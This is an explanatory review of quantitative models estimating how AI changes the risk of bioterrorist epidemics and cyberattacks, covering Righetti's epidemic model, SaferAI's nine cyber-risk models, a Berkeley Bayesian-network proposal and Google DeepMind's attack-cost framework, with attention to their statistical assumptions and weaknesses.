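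Participants in the trial have good reasons to stay for the full three months. Suppose that AI adds 10 percentage points to the technical success rate of attackers who last at least that long, and nothing for those who stop sooner. Since 32 per cent of attackers last that long, the average gain is 3.2 points, and the overall technical success rate rises to about 4 per cent instead of 11. This change alone lowers the annual chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario from 1.14 per cent to about 0.7 per cent.

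AI could also help people succeed in less than three months or keep them from giving up, which would make the gain larger. A trial could provide some evidence of these effects by recording when each participant succeeded and whether the others were still making progress, since the final success rate alone is not enough to show them.

Chance could also affect the trial's result. If the trial has 50 people in each group, a difference of 10 percentage points is only five people, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 1 to 19 points. To address this, Righetti asks readers to assume that another team has replicated the finding.

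### Differences between people

Righetti's estimates differ across the three groups, with biologists better than other people at making a virus, better at avoiding detection and more likely to try.

The parameter table shows how much using averages for the whole population would distort the result. Averaged over all 220 million people, the chance of technical success is about 0.2 per cent at baseline, the chance of operational success is 26 per cent and the number who try is 0.012 per million. Multiplying these averages gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.027 per cent, a sixth of the figure with separate groups. With AI, the same method gives 0.53 per cent, about half the figure with separate groups. AI would therefore appear to increase the chance of an epidemic twentyfold instead of sevenfold, from the same underlying estimates.

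The same problem can arise within a group. In an invented example, a tenth of science graduates are talented and have an 8.2 per cent chance of technical success, while the rest have a 0.2 per cent chance. The average is still 1 per cent. If the talented graduates are five times as likely as the rest to try, the group's baseline risk is three times the figure calculated from the averages. If AI then adds 10 percentage points to everyone's chance of success and doubles the number who try, the group's risk rises about 9-fold, whereas a calculation from the averages would give a 22-fold rise.

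Righetti gives biologists a higher rate of intent because they are more aware of bioterrorism as an option and have a better chance of success. Nobody knows whether ability and intent go together like this. Several of the report's reviewers thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. Research on lone attackers finds that many are incompetent and make operational mistakes. If the people who want to attack are less capable than others with the same education, the model overestimates the baseline.

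Righetti rightly accounts for the link between technical and operational success by estimating the chance of the second given the first, but the estimate is less clear. Righetti writes that about 20 per cent of ordinary novices would overcome the operational obstacles and that the figure for those who succeed in the laboratory should be 50 per cent, but uses 26 per cent in the calculations. If the figure were 50 per cent for both less qualified groups, the annual chance with AI would be almost 2 per cent. One reviewer could not estimate the conditional figure because the two abilities were "too intertwined".

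### Routes that the model merges or leaves out

As an attack tree, the model has an OR node joining the three groups and an AND node within each group. The AND is sound because someone has to have the ability, decide to try and avoid being stopped, and the virus has to spread. Adding up the groups is also reasonable, because attacks are so rare that the chance of two in the same year hardly affects the total.

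The model uses a single probability for technical success, which covers many steps. This avoids multiplying a long list of middling probabilities. Righetti tried the step-by-step method as a check. An expert who faced 14 steps with a 3 per cent chance of error at each would succeed 65 per cent of the time, and that falls to 9 per cent if the chance of error is 16 per cent. Righetti gave these calculations little weight and noted that they are too low because they treat the steps as independent.

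The model treats an attack by a small group like an attack by one person. But if five science graduates worked separately and only one of them needed to succeed in providing the virus, the group's baseline chance of technical success would be nearly 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single graduate. A group could also combine one member's technical skill with another's ability to avoid detection.

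The model excludes larger groups, states, accidents, weapons that do not cause epidemics, and attackers who steal or buy a virus instead of making one. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. The result is a lower bound only if the estimate for lone attackers is not too high. Some people who use AI to attempt a biological attack might have carried out another kind of attack without it, and the baseline should include the harm they would have done.

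### The review by experts and forecasters

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed a draft in March and April 2025. They gave a range for each parameter and saw what the model made of their answers. They then gave overall estimates, which could differ from the model's, and could revise everything after seeing the other reviewers' reasoning. Their median answers were:

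| Estimate | All 11 reviewers | The six experts |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, with AI | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, baseline | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, with AI | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

Righetti emphasises that these figures are close to the report's, given how uncertain everyone was. The estimates of uplift agree less closely. Righetti's medians rise by 12,000 deaths a year, the whole panel's by 6,000 and the experts' by 2,000. Subtracting medians is rough, but it suggests that people can agree fairly well about the level of risk while disagreeing about how much AI adds to it.

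The medians also hide large disagreements between reviewers. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. Three reviewers chose not to raise their estimates of how many people would try, and one of them called the change "too speculative". Another did not expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems.

The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates and arguments before giving their own, which probably drew their answers closer to the report's. Righetti acknowledges this and considers it a tradeoff for giving them more information. Righetti also chose the experts from a convenience sample, but tried to include people who had published different views.

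### Other forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The larger survey Righetti used as evidence was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

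This fivefold increase is similar to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates cover different events. The survey included accidents and all kinds of attackers, and its threshold for deaths was ten times higher. The estimates are also not fully independent. Righetti used the survey's answers to help set several parameters and recruited the five superforecasters from its participants, although the report's baseline was set before Righetti knew the survey's overall figure.

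Some people doubt that such estimates are worth acting on. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) also treats a biological attack as a chain of steps, but Righetti cites it as an example of the view that talk of AI-assisted attacks is still speculative.

For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The respondents then learned that a 2025 laboratory trial had found no significant benefit from AI for novices. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

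Parry and colleagues also examined how a different result in a future trial would change the estimated risk of an outbreak. If 25 per cent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of those without it, the median estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore only about doubled the estimated risk.

Righetti's chain gives a similar result if AI affects only science graduates' chance of technical success. Raising that chance from 1 to 5 per cent multiplies the annual chance of an epidemic by 1.8, because about three-quarters of the baseline risk comes from biologists, whom the change does not affect. The sevenfold increase in Righetti's scenario requires an elevenfold gain for the graduates, large gains for the other two groups, and a doubling of the number of people without a biology doctorate who are willing to try.

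## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Righetti had very few past attacks to estimate the risk of bioterrorism from. Cyberattacks happen every day, and police forces, government agencies and security companies publish figures on them, so a model of cyber misuse can start from better data. In December 2025 SaferAI published nine such models, along with the method paper containing its formula for expected harm. For each type of attack, Murray and colleagues estimate the yearly losses if attackers have no useful AI, if they have the best AI of October 2025, and if they have an AI that can solve even the hardest tasks selected from two hacking benchmarks. The models developed from a March 2025 pilot, which linked one benchmark to a single factor.

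### Attack stages instead of detailed trees

Murray and colleagues gave three reasons for not drawing an attack tree for a typical network of each kind, such as a bank's or a power company's. AI may help a lot against one network and very little against another, so no single network can represent the rest. Data on particular networks are sparse. Experts would also have to supply a very large number of probabilities, including how each one depends on the others. They concluded that attack trees "capture the wrong level of abstraction" for this purpose.

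SaferAI's models use general stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups them under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or spreading to other machines. A model includes a stage only if failing at it would stop the attack. The ransomware model, for example, has no separate stage for avoiding detection, because skill at this already improves an attacker's chances at the other stages. This is a sensible way to limit double counting when differently named steps depend on the same skill.

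Because the models have so few stages, each probability has to cover many steps. The one for spreading through a network, for example, covers every move from one machine to the next. A 65 per cent chance could mean four moves with a 90 per cent chance each, or one difficult move followed by several easy ones that reuse the same method. The expert has to work this out mentally. In their method paper, Murray and colleagues describe the opposite problem. When experts estimate very narrow steps, they may each imagine a different attack, and the combined numbers may not describe any real attack.

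Where it helps, the models divide a stage into parts joined by AND, OR or CHOICE. At an OR node the attacker can try all the options. If two options are independent,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

With chances of 50 and 20 per cent, as at each barrier in the office break-in, that gives 60 per cent. A CHOICE node also requires only one success, but the attacker can try only one option. In the method paper's example, an attacker could send stolen data out over the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but doing both would risk exposure. With the same two chances, the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success when picking the better option and 35 per cent when tossing a coin.

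These models are still attack trees in a sense, with one large AND node and a few smaller nodes inside it. Murray and colleagues write that they "do not reject trees", and place the tree fragments inside a Bayesian network that also contains the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. They object more to the detail of a network-specific tree than to AND and OR nodes.

The method paper counts 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack. SaferAI chose nine, favouring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. It grades the attackers on a scale by RAND, a US research organisation. The scale runs from OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

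| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing to redirect payments |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell |
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Banks, shops and telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic |
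| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| Crime syndicate (OC3) | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level group (OC4) | Regional power company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level group (OC4) | Large power company | Sabotage |
| Top state unit (OC5) | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

### Ransomware against smaller companies

Murray and colleagues publish the full working for one scenario, in which a syndicate of about ten people steals a smaller company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. Without AI, the most likely values give

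10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The 6.4 per cent is the product of nine stages, whose chances range from 50 to 90 per cent. The last part of the table's data, on recovery, excludes the ransom itself, which adds about $165,000 per successful attack on average because only about 30 per cent of victims pay. The AI columns show the most likely values from the simulated experts:

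| Quantity | No useful AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves the hardest selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this attack | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious software | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
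| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The baseline is better founded than Righetti's or Bunn's, but the public data mostly cover successful attacks because criminals and victims rarely report failures. To estimate attempts, Murray and colleagues divided about 35 successes per group per year by an assumed success rate of 10 per cent, which gave 350. Using the 6.4 per cent success rate from their own chain would have given about 550. They settled on 200, mainly because a ten-person group could probably manage only about 150.

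Errors in the number of attempts and the chance of success can cancel out in an estimate of baseline harm, but they still affect the estimate of uplift. AI could multiply a 6 per cent success rate tenfold, but it couldn't double a 60 per cent rate.

In the October 2025 column, none of the five stages in the table improves by more than about a quarter, but together the improvements multiply the chance of success by about 1.6. With the stronger AI, the factor is about 2.1.

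The most likely values for each stage are only a rough guide, because multiplying them doesn't give the most likely success rate for the whole attack. For October 2025, the product is roughly 10 per cent, but the simulation's most likely value is 1.6 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.4 to 15 per cent. The ranges for several stages extend far below their most likely values, and one low draw is enough to make the whole attack unlikely. For running malicious software, the range goes down to 10 per cent.

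### Conditioning each stage on the one before

The chance that every stage succeeds is always

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

where s₁ is success at the first stage and the vertical bar means "given". By the tenth stage, the expert has to imagine an attacker who has already passed nine others. Murray and colleagues simplify the question by conditioning each stage only on the previous one:

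P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × …

They justify this by pointing out that the attack fails if any stage fails, but that isn't quite enough to make the shortcut exact. It is exact if success at one stage implies success at all earlier ones, as when an attacker can't attempt a stage without passing those before it. It is also exact if the earlier stages carry no extra information about the next one.

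Suppose half of all attackers have a 90 per cent chance of passing each of ten stages, and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The true chance that a randomly chosen attacker passes all ten is 17.4 per cent. If attackers stop at their first failure, anyone who has passed stage nine has also passed the first eight, and the shortcut gives the correct answer. If attackers can attempt every stage even after failing an earlier one, the shortcut gives 8.4 per cent, because passing one stage is weaker evidence of skill than passing nine. This is still much closer to the true figure than the 0.1 per cent obtained by multiplying the average rates.

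The stages in MITRE ATT&CK have no fixed order, and an attacker may return to one several times, so success at one stage does not always imply success at those listed before it. However, the baseline estimates seem to use more information than the formula requires. For example, the 90 per cent chance of collecting data assumes that the attacker gained administrator rights three stages earlier. The shortcut therefore probably introduces less error in this model than the formula alone would suggest.

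A more serious problem is that success comes in degrees. An attacker may get into a network but leave traces that make later stages harder. In an invented example, an attacker gets in quietly 30 per cent of the time, gets in noisily 30 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. A later stage succeeds 80 per cent of the time after a quiet entry and 20 per cent of the time after a noisy one, or 50 per cent on average. AI then makes half of the noisy entries quiet. The chance of getting in is still 60 per cent, so the entry stage shows no uplift. The chance of success at the later stage rises to 65 per cent, but an expert who sees no way for AI to help at that stage will leave the estimate at 50 per cent.

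The models can also miss AI's help with preparation. The ransomware model gives finding a target and obtaining tools a 100 per cent chance of success, because the attack cannot start without them. If AI helps criminals find better targets or make better tools, the benefit appears in the model only if the experts remember to raise their estimates for later stages. The model also counts an attack that steals data but fails to encrypt it as a failure, although the victim still has to pay for the clean-up.

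### From a benchmark score to a risk estimate

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues link each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 problems from hacking competitions, and the time the fastest human team took to solve each one is a natural measure of its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no similar measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in several ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result.

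The experts then estimated each factor for an AI that could solve tasks up to a given level of difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. The method paper defines solving a task as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. With these estimates, an analyst can look up a new AI model's scores and estimate the risk from it without another round of interviews.

Real models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, however. In the best BountyBench result SaferAI had, the AI solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. SaferAI added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks it could include, starting from the easiest, before their ranks added up to more than 113. The first 14 add up to 105, so SaferAI treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The AI had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones, and it had three attempts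 at each task. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and it is hard to say whether it overstates or understates what such an AI could do for a criminal.

The mapping helps account for causes that the steps share. Suppose analysts don't know whether an AI will be weak, with a 50 per cent chance of success at each of four steps, or strong, with an 80 per cent chance. If the two are equally likely, multiplying the average chances gives an 18 per cent chance of overall success. The correct figure is 24 per cent, because an AI that is strong at one step is strong at all of them. Once the analysts know the AI's benchmark score, they can use the matching column of probabilities for every step, which removes this error.

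Other shared causes remain, including the target's security and the attacker's skill, which varies even within a single level of RAND's scale. SaferAI cites a shortage of security staff to explain its baseline figures at several stages, so a company that is weak at one stage is probably weak at the others. Conditional estimates can account for this, but only if the experts adjust them enough. The method paper also notes that the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people might attempt an attack that works more often.

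The benchmarks fit some factors poorly. Neither tests social engineering. SaferAI uses Cybench to estimate how often victims pay a ransom, partly because the benchmark includes cryptography, but several of the human experts struggled to see how an AI's skill at hacking puzzles would carry over to negotiation. The estimates for such factors depend on what the experts think a good hacking score implies about an AI's other abilities.

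### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on ransomware against smaller companies. This scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate included a best guess, a range and reasons. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. To save time, SaferAI didn't ask how AI would change stages that already had at least an 85 per cent chance of success.

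Their discussions show that much of the uncertainty is about criminals' behaviour. Some thought AI would bring in new groups by making the technical work easier. Others replied that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is gaining its members' trust, and that one well-known operation had required a deposit of one bitcoin. They also disagreed about whether groups would attempt more attacks. AI could save a group a great deal of time, but the group might not want to attract more police attention by attacking more often.

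For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI simulated the experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, descriptions of five specialists and asking for an estimate from each one's point of view. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower.

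These differences also multiply. If one panel's figures for groups, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its estimate of total harm will be an eighth of the other's. The human experts' estimates of uplift in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The human average also depends heavily on a few high estimates, since it lies above the range that contains the middle half of the results. With nine experts, one person can shift the average a lot. If eight expect risk to double and one expects it to rise a hundredfold, the average is a thirteenfold rise. One of the nine gave a value that was a third of the baseline they were supposed to start from, and another gave the same answer on one factor for every level of AI.

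The simulated experts' caution may come partly from their instructions. One specialist's description calls for "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another's says the expert is risk-averse. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because all five were the same model given different descriptions. In some cases they estimated less uplift from an AI that could solve harder tasks, although SaferAI had told them that this AI could also solve all the easier ones.

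The comparison for October 2025 is further complicated because the human experts worked with fewer benchmark tasks, so SaferAI had to place the AI of the time at a slightly different point on the experts' scale. For BountyBench, it chose a task that the paper ranks 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is correct, SaferAI should have followed its own rule to a much easier task, ranked third, and the human estimates would be for a stronger AI than intended.

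SaferAI also tested whether a human reviewer would catch errors in its baselines. Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer 12 probabilities with the reasons for them, after deliberately falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and covered only baseline figures, for which there are some data, and nobody can check an estimate of uplift from a future AI in the same way.

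In each run, the simulation draws all the factors from the same expert's estimates. An expert who thinks AI will help everywhere therefore produces some runs with high values throughout. DHS's 2006 simulation lost this connection between factors. SaferAI still draws the factors separately within one expert's ranges, so it doesn't account for that expert being unsure whether AI will help at all.

### Where the estimated risk rises and falls

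The best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalised messages and collect information about their recipients. The estimated risk was even higher for an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

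In two scenarios, espionage by a top state unit and ransomware against large companies, the AI of October 2025 lowered the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated experts thought that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The experts also often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average even when the best guess stayed the same.

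This second effect can be large. SaferAI averages a quantity's lowest, most likely and highest possible values, giving the most likely value four times the weight of each of the others. If these values are 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10. If the averages for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage all fell by the same proportion, expected harm would fall by about 60 per cent, even with every best guess unchanged. The estimated falls in harm are therefore weak evidence that AI makes any attack less dangerous, and the same effect may have hidden some of the uplift in the other scenarios.

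A reported campaign also casts doubt on the result for espionage. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recount Anthropic's finding in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign's tactical work. A capable group is unlikely to hand over so much of its work to a tool that mostly hinders it, though the campaign doesn't show how much more the group achieved with AI than it would have without it.

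Murray and colleagues say of all these figures that they "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think the models can still help people compare risks and decide which defences to work on first. Those comparisons also need some care, because the two scenarios with the lowest uplift rank there partly due to how the simulated experts set their ranges.

The models also assume that defenders do not improve and that attackers can get around any safeguards. Both assumptions matter when deciding whether to release an AI model. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This factor should apply only to the harm AI adds, since attackers without AI are still dangerous. If losses are $100 million without AI and $200 million with it, and a quarter of attackers get access, the expected losses are $125 million, assuming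 that the attackers are otherwise alike.

Adding up the nine results would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime either, because the scenarios cover only part of that risk and can overlap. Some of the simulated experts expected the new ransomware groups to be existing gangs that had switched from other kinds of attack. If so, part of the increase in one scenario should appear as a decrease in another.

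### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

SaferAI measures efficacy and volume uplift as ratios:

efficacy uplift = expected chance of success with AI ÷ expected chance of success at baseline

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts per attacker at baseline)

In the ransomware table, the most likely values give a volume uplift of about 1.3 for the AI of October 2025 and a little over 2 for the stronger AI. The corresponding efficacy uplifts are about 1.6 and 2.1. A company may need more staff to deal with more attacks of the same quality, but new defences to deal with better attacks.

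Both measures also depend on what counts as an attempt. Counting from the moment a criminal scans a company's systems gives more attempts and a lower success rate than counting from the moment the criminal tries to break in. AI that helps criminals pick out vulnerable companies would look like efficacy uplift if scans count as attempts, and might look like volume uplift if only break-in attempts count.

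SaferAI has no formula for target uplift, which is the move to larger or better-defended victims, so it compares pairs of scenarios. In the ransomware pair, AI increased the number of groups attacking smaller companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones, so there was no clear sign of target uplift. In the power company pair, the number of attackers grew more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks grew less for large targets.

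In the clearest case of target uplift, a type of attacker never goes after a type of target without AI. The baseline is then zero, so a ratio cannot measure the uplift. The analyst has to estimate the number of attacks directly, with no past cases to start from, as Bunn and Mueller did for nuclear terrorism.

### Today's models on the 2025 scale

SaferAI's "state of the art" is now more than a year old, and part of it was already out of date when SaferAI published its models. For Cybench, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55 per cent of the 37 tasks that Anthropic tested. SaferAI matched that score to the 19th of the 42 tasks on its list, a task that the fastest human team had solved in 43 minutes. The BountyBench level came from an older OpenAI model, because the public results did not include newer ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this probably understated what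 AI could do even in October 2025.

Cybench scores had been rising quickly, from 12.5 per cent for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 20 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and 55 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn, although the test conditions were not identical. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the best models of late 2026 belong well above the October 2025 level. SaferAI's estimates for an AI that solves the hardest selected tasks are probably the better guide to them, at least for the factors linked to Cybench. Placing a model exactly requires its task-by-task results on both benchmarks, because an overall percentage does not show which tasks the model can solve reliably.

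The estimated risk also stops rising once an AI model can solve the hardest selected task, even if the next model is far more useful to an attacker. SaferAI chose these benchmarks partly because no AI model was close to a perfect score. To keep its risk models useful, SaferAI would have to add harder tests and ask experts for new estimates.

### A Bayesian network for setting thresholds

A month after SaferAI's models appeared, Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, also proposed Bayesian networks for estimating cyber risk from AI. They want to help developers and governments decide when that risk becomes intolerable. They found that many existing thresholds rely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence of harm. They use phishing as a case study to show how analysts could turn a general concern into measurable quantities and combine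 them, but they do not propose a threshold.

The two groups agree that capability tests are not enough and that estimates should show their uncertainty. But SaferAI's networks run forward, from a benchmark score to an estimate of harm, while Jackson and colleagues want a network that combines several kinds of evidence, including benchmarks and tests by human attackers, and updates its estimates as new information comes in.

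Updating means reasoning backward from what happens to its likely causes. Suppose analysts think it equally likely that AI has left the success rate of phishing emails at 2 per cent or raised it to 4 per cent. A company then finds that 8 of 200 independent emails succeeded. That result is about five times as likely at the higher rate, so the analysts should be about 83 per cent confident that the rate has risen. SaferAI's networks are less suited to updating because Murray and colleagues simplified the links between stages. They say the networks cannot represent, for example, how success at one stage changes the chance of success at another.

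Backward reasoning requires data that most organisations do not have. The company in the example would have to know how many phishing emails it received, including those its staff ignored, and rule out other reasons for the change, such as new staff or a weaker spam filter. SaferAI had the same difficulty with its baselines.

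## Google DeepMind's cost estimates for cyberattack steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind add up the costs of an attack's stages, whereas SaferAI multiplies the stages' chances of success. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the cost of work that has so far taken skilled people a long time. They propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI improves, and compare this to how a statistics office measures inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

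### Filling the basket

Rodriguez and colleagues started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and databases of past incidents. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing and malware, that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI. They described each attack as a chain of up to seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's final aim.

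The 12,000 records show what attackers tried to do with AI, which may differ from what it helped them do. They also appear to come mostly from known hacking groups' use of Google's Gemini models. If so, they largely leave out groups that Google had not identified and anyone who used another company's model.

A basket can also understate how much AI saves attackers, because they can switch to attacks that have become cheaper. Suppose two types of attack each cost $100,000, and AI cuts one to $20,000. The price of a basket containing both falls by 40 per cent, but an attacker willing to use either now pays 80 per cent less. Economists have the same problem when they measure consumer prices. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket as attackers adapt, which should reduce the error, but the updates will always lag behind the attackers.

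### The cost of repeating thirteen attacks

To find which stages of an attack take the most work or money, Rodriguez and colleagues selected 13 very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the WannaCry ransomware. Ten Google specialists in offensive security each assessed two of the attacks. For every stage, they estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. They gave ranges and listed direct expenses, such as hardware, separately. They also estimated the minimum a sophisticated attacker would need, so that the original attackers' mistakes would not inflate the figures. Every estimate then went to a second expert for comparison or comment.

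Rodriguez and colleagues priced the work at a salary of $500,000 a year and calculated each stage's share of the total. They call a stage a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Researching the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
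| Achieving the final aim | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting a weakness | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Controlling them remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installing them | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The average shares must include attacks in which the stage was not a bottleneck, since four of them are below 10 per cent.

Preparing tools has the largest average share of an attack's cost, but the final stage has by far the largest average cost in dollars because of a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without it, the final stage's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its average share falls from 17.6 per cent to 11 per cent. With so few attacks, one unusual case can change which stage looks most expensive.

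### Fifty hacking challenges

To test the skills that the bottlenecks require, Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs and matched each one to at least one bottleneck. In each challenge, the AI has to complete a hacking task to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Because the challenges were not public, the AI was unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

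Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now outdated, and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple errors in its commands or got stuck trying small variations of failed approaches. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

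The success rate was 40 per cent for staying hidden, 30 per cent for developing malicious software, 11 per cent for gathering information and 6 per cent for exploiting weaknesses. If each challenge counts towards only one skill, these rates correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16 challenges, so the last two each depend on a single success.

Rodriguez and colleagues drew attention to the skill of staying hidden, which they thought other evaluators had neglected. They consider it most relevant to installing tools and controlling them remotely. In their own survey, however, those two stages together account for less than 10 per cent of an attack's cost on average, which is the most that automating both could save. Either the skill matters less than its success rate suggests, or its main benefit, such as a lower risk of arrest, is not measured in days of work.

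Success rates also don't show how much work an AI saves an attacker. An AI that solves 30 per cent of the challenges might save much more than 30 per cent of the work if it does the slow parts of tasks that a person then finishes, or much less if a person has to check everything it produces. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to measure how long the AI takes compared with a person, and to combine such measurements into a "cost differential score". They published success rates and a colour-coded chart of possible savings, but no estimate of how much cheaper any attack had become.

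### Adding costs and multiplying chances

Costs add up along a chain, so the most an attacker can save at any stage is what that stage costs. If AI cuts the cost of each stage by some proportion, then

total saving = (stage 1's share × its cut) + (stage 2's share × its cut) + …

where the shares and the total are fractions of the original cost. Eliminating a stage that takes 10 per cent of the cost saves 10 per cent, and halving its cost saves 5 per cent. Probabilities behave quite differently, as an invented attack with five stages shows:

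| Stage | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 90% |
| B | $30,000 | 90% |
| C | $15,000 | 90% |
| D | $10,000 | 90% |
| E | $5,000 | 1% |

The attack costs $100,000 and succeeds 0.66 per cent of the time. By the 10 per cent rule, every stage except E is a bottleneck. Making stage A free would cut the cost to $60,000, while making E free would cut it only to $95,000. But E most limits the attack's chance of success. Raising E's success rate to 50 per cent would raise the attack's to 33 per cent, while making any other single stage certain to succeed would raise it only to 0.73 per cent.

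Dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success gives the average cost of a successful attack, which is about $15 million if attackers pay for all five stages every time. Making stage A free lowers that to about $9 million. Raising stage E's chance of success to 50 per cent lowers it to about $305,000, without changing the cost of an attempt.

A cost survey can reveal a stage like E if the experts count failed attempts. If attackers can repeat E on its own, at $5,000 a try, they will spend $500,000 on average before it works, which makes E by far the largest bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues asked what it would take to reproduce the original attackers' results at each stage, so their experts may have allowed for some failed tries. But all 13 attacks had already happened, and a stage at which attackers nearly always fail is unlikely to appear in famous attacks. Attackers may also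 be unable to repeat a stage if the first failure alerts the victim.

Adding costs has some advantages over multiplying probabilities. Splitting a stage in two doesn't change the total cost, but it can wrongly lower the product of probabilities. An error at one stage also can't multiply errors at the others. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that analysts can measure defences in the same way, by the cost they impose on an attacker who uses AI. SaferAI, which puts more weight on probabilities, thinks probabilities may suit a wider range of risks.

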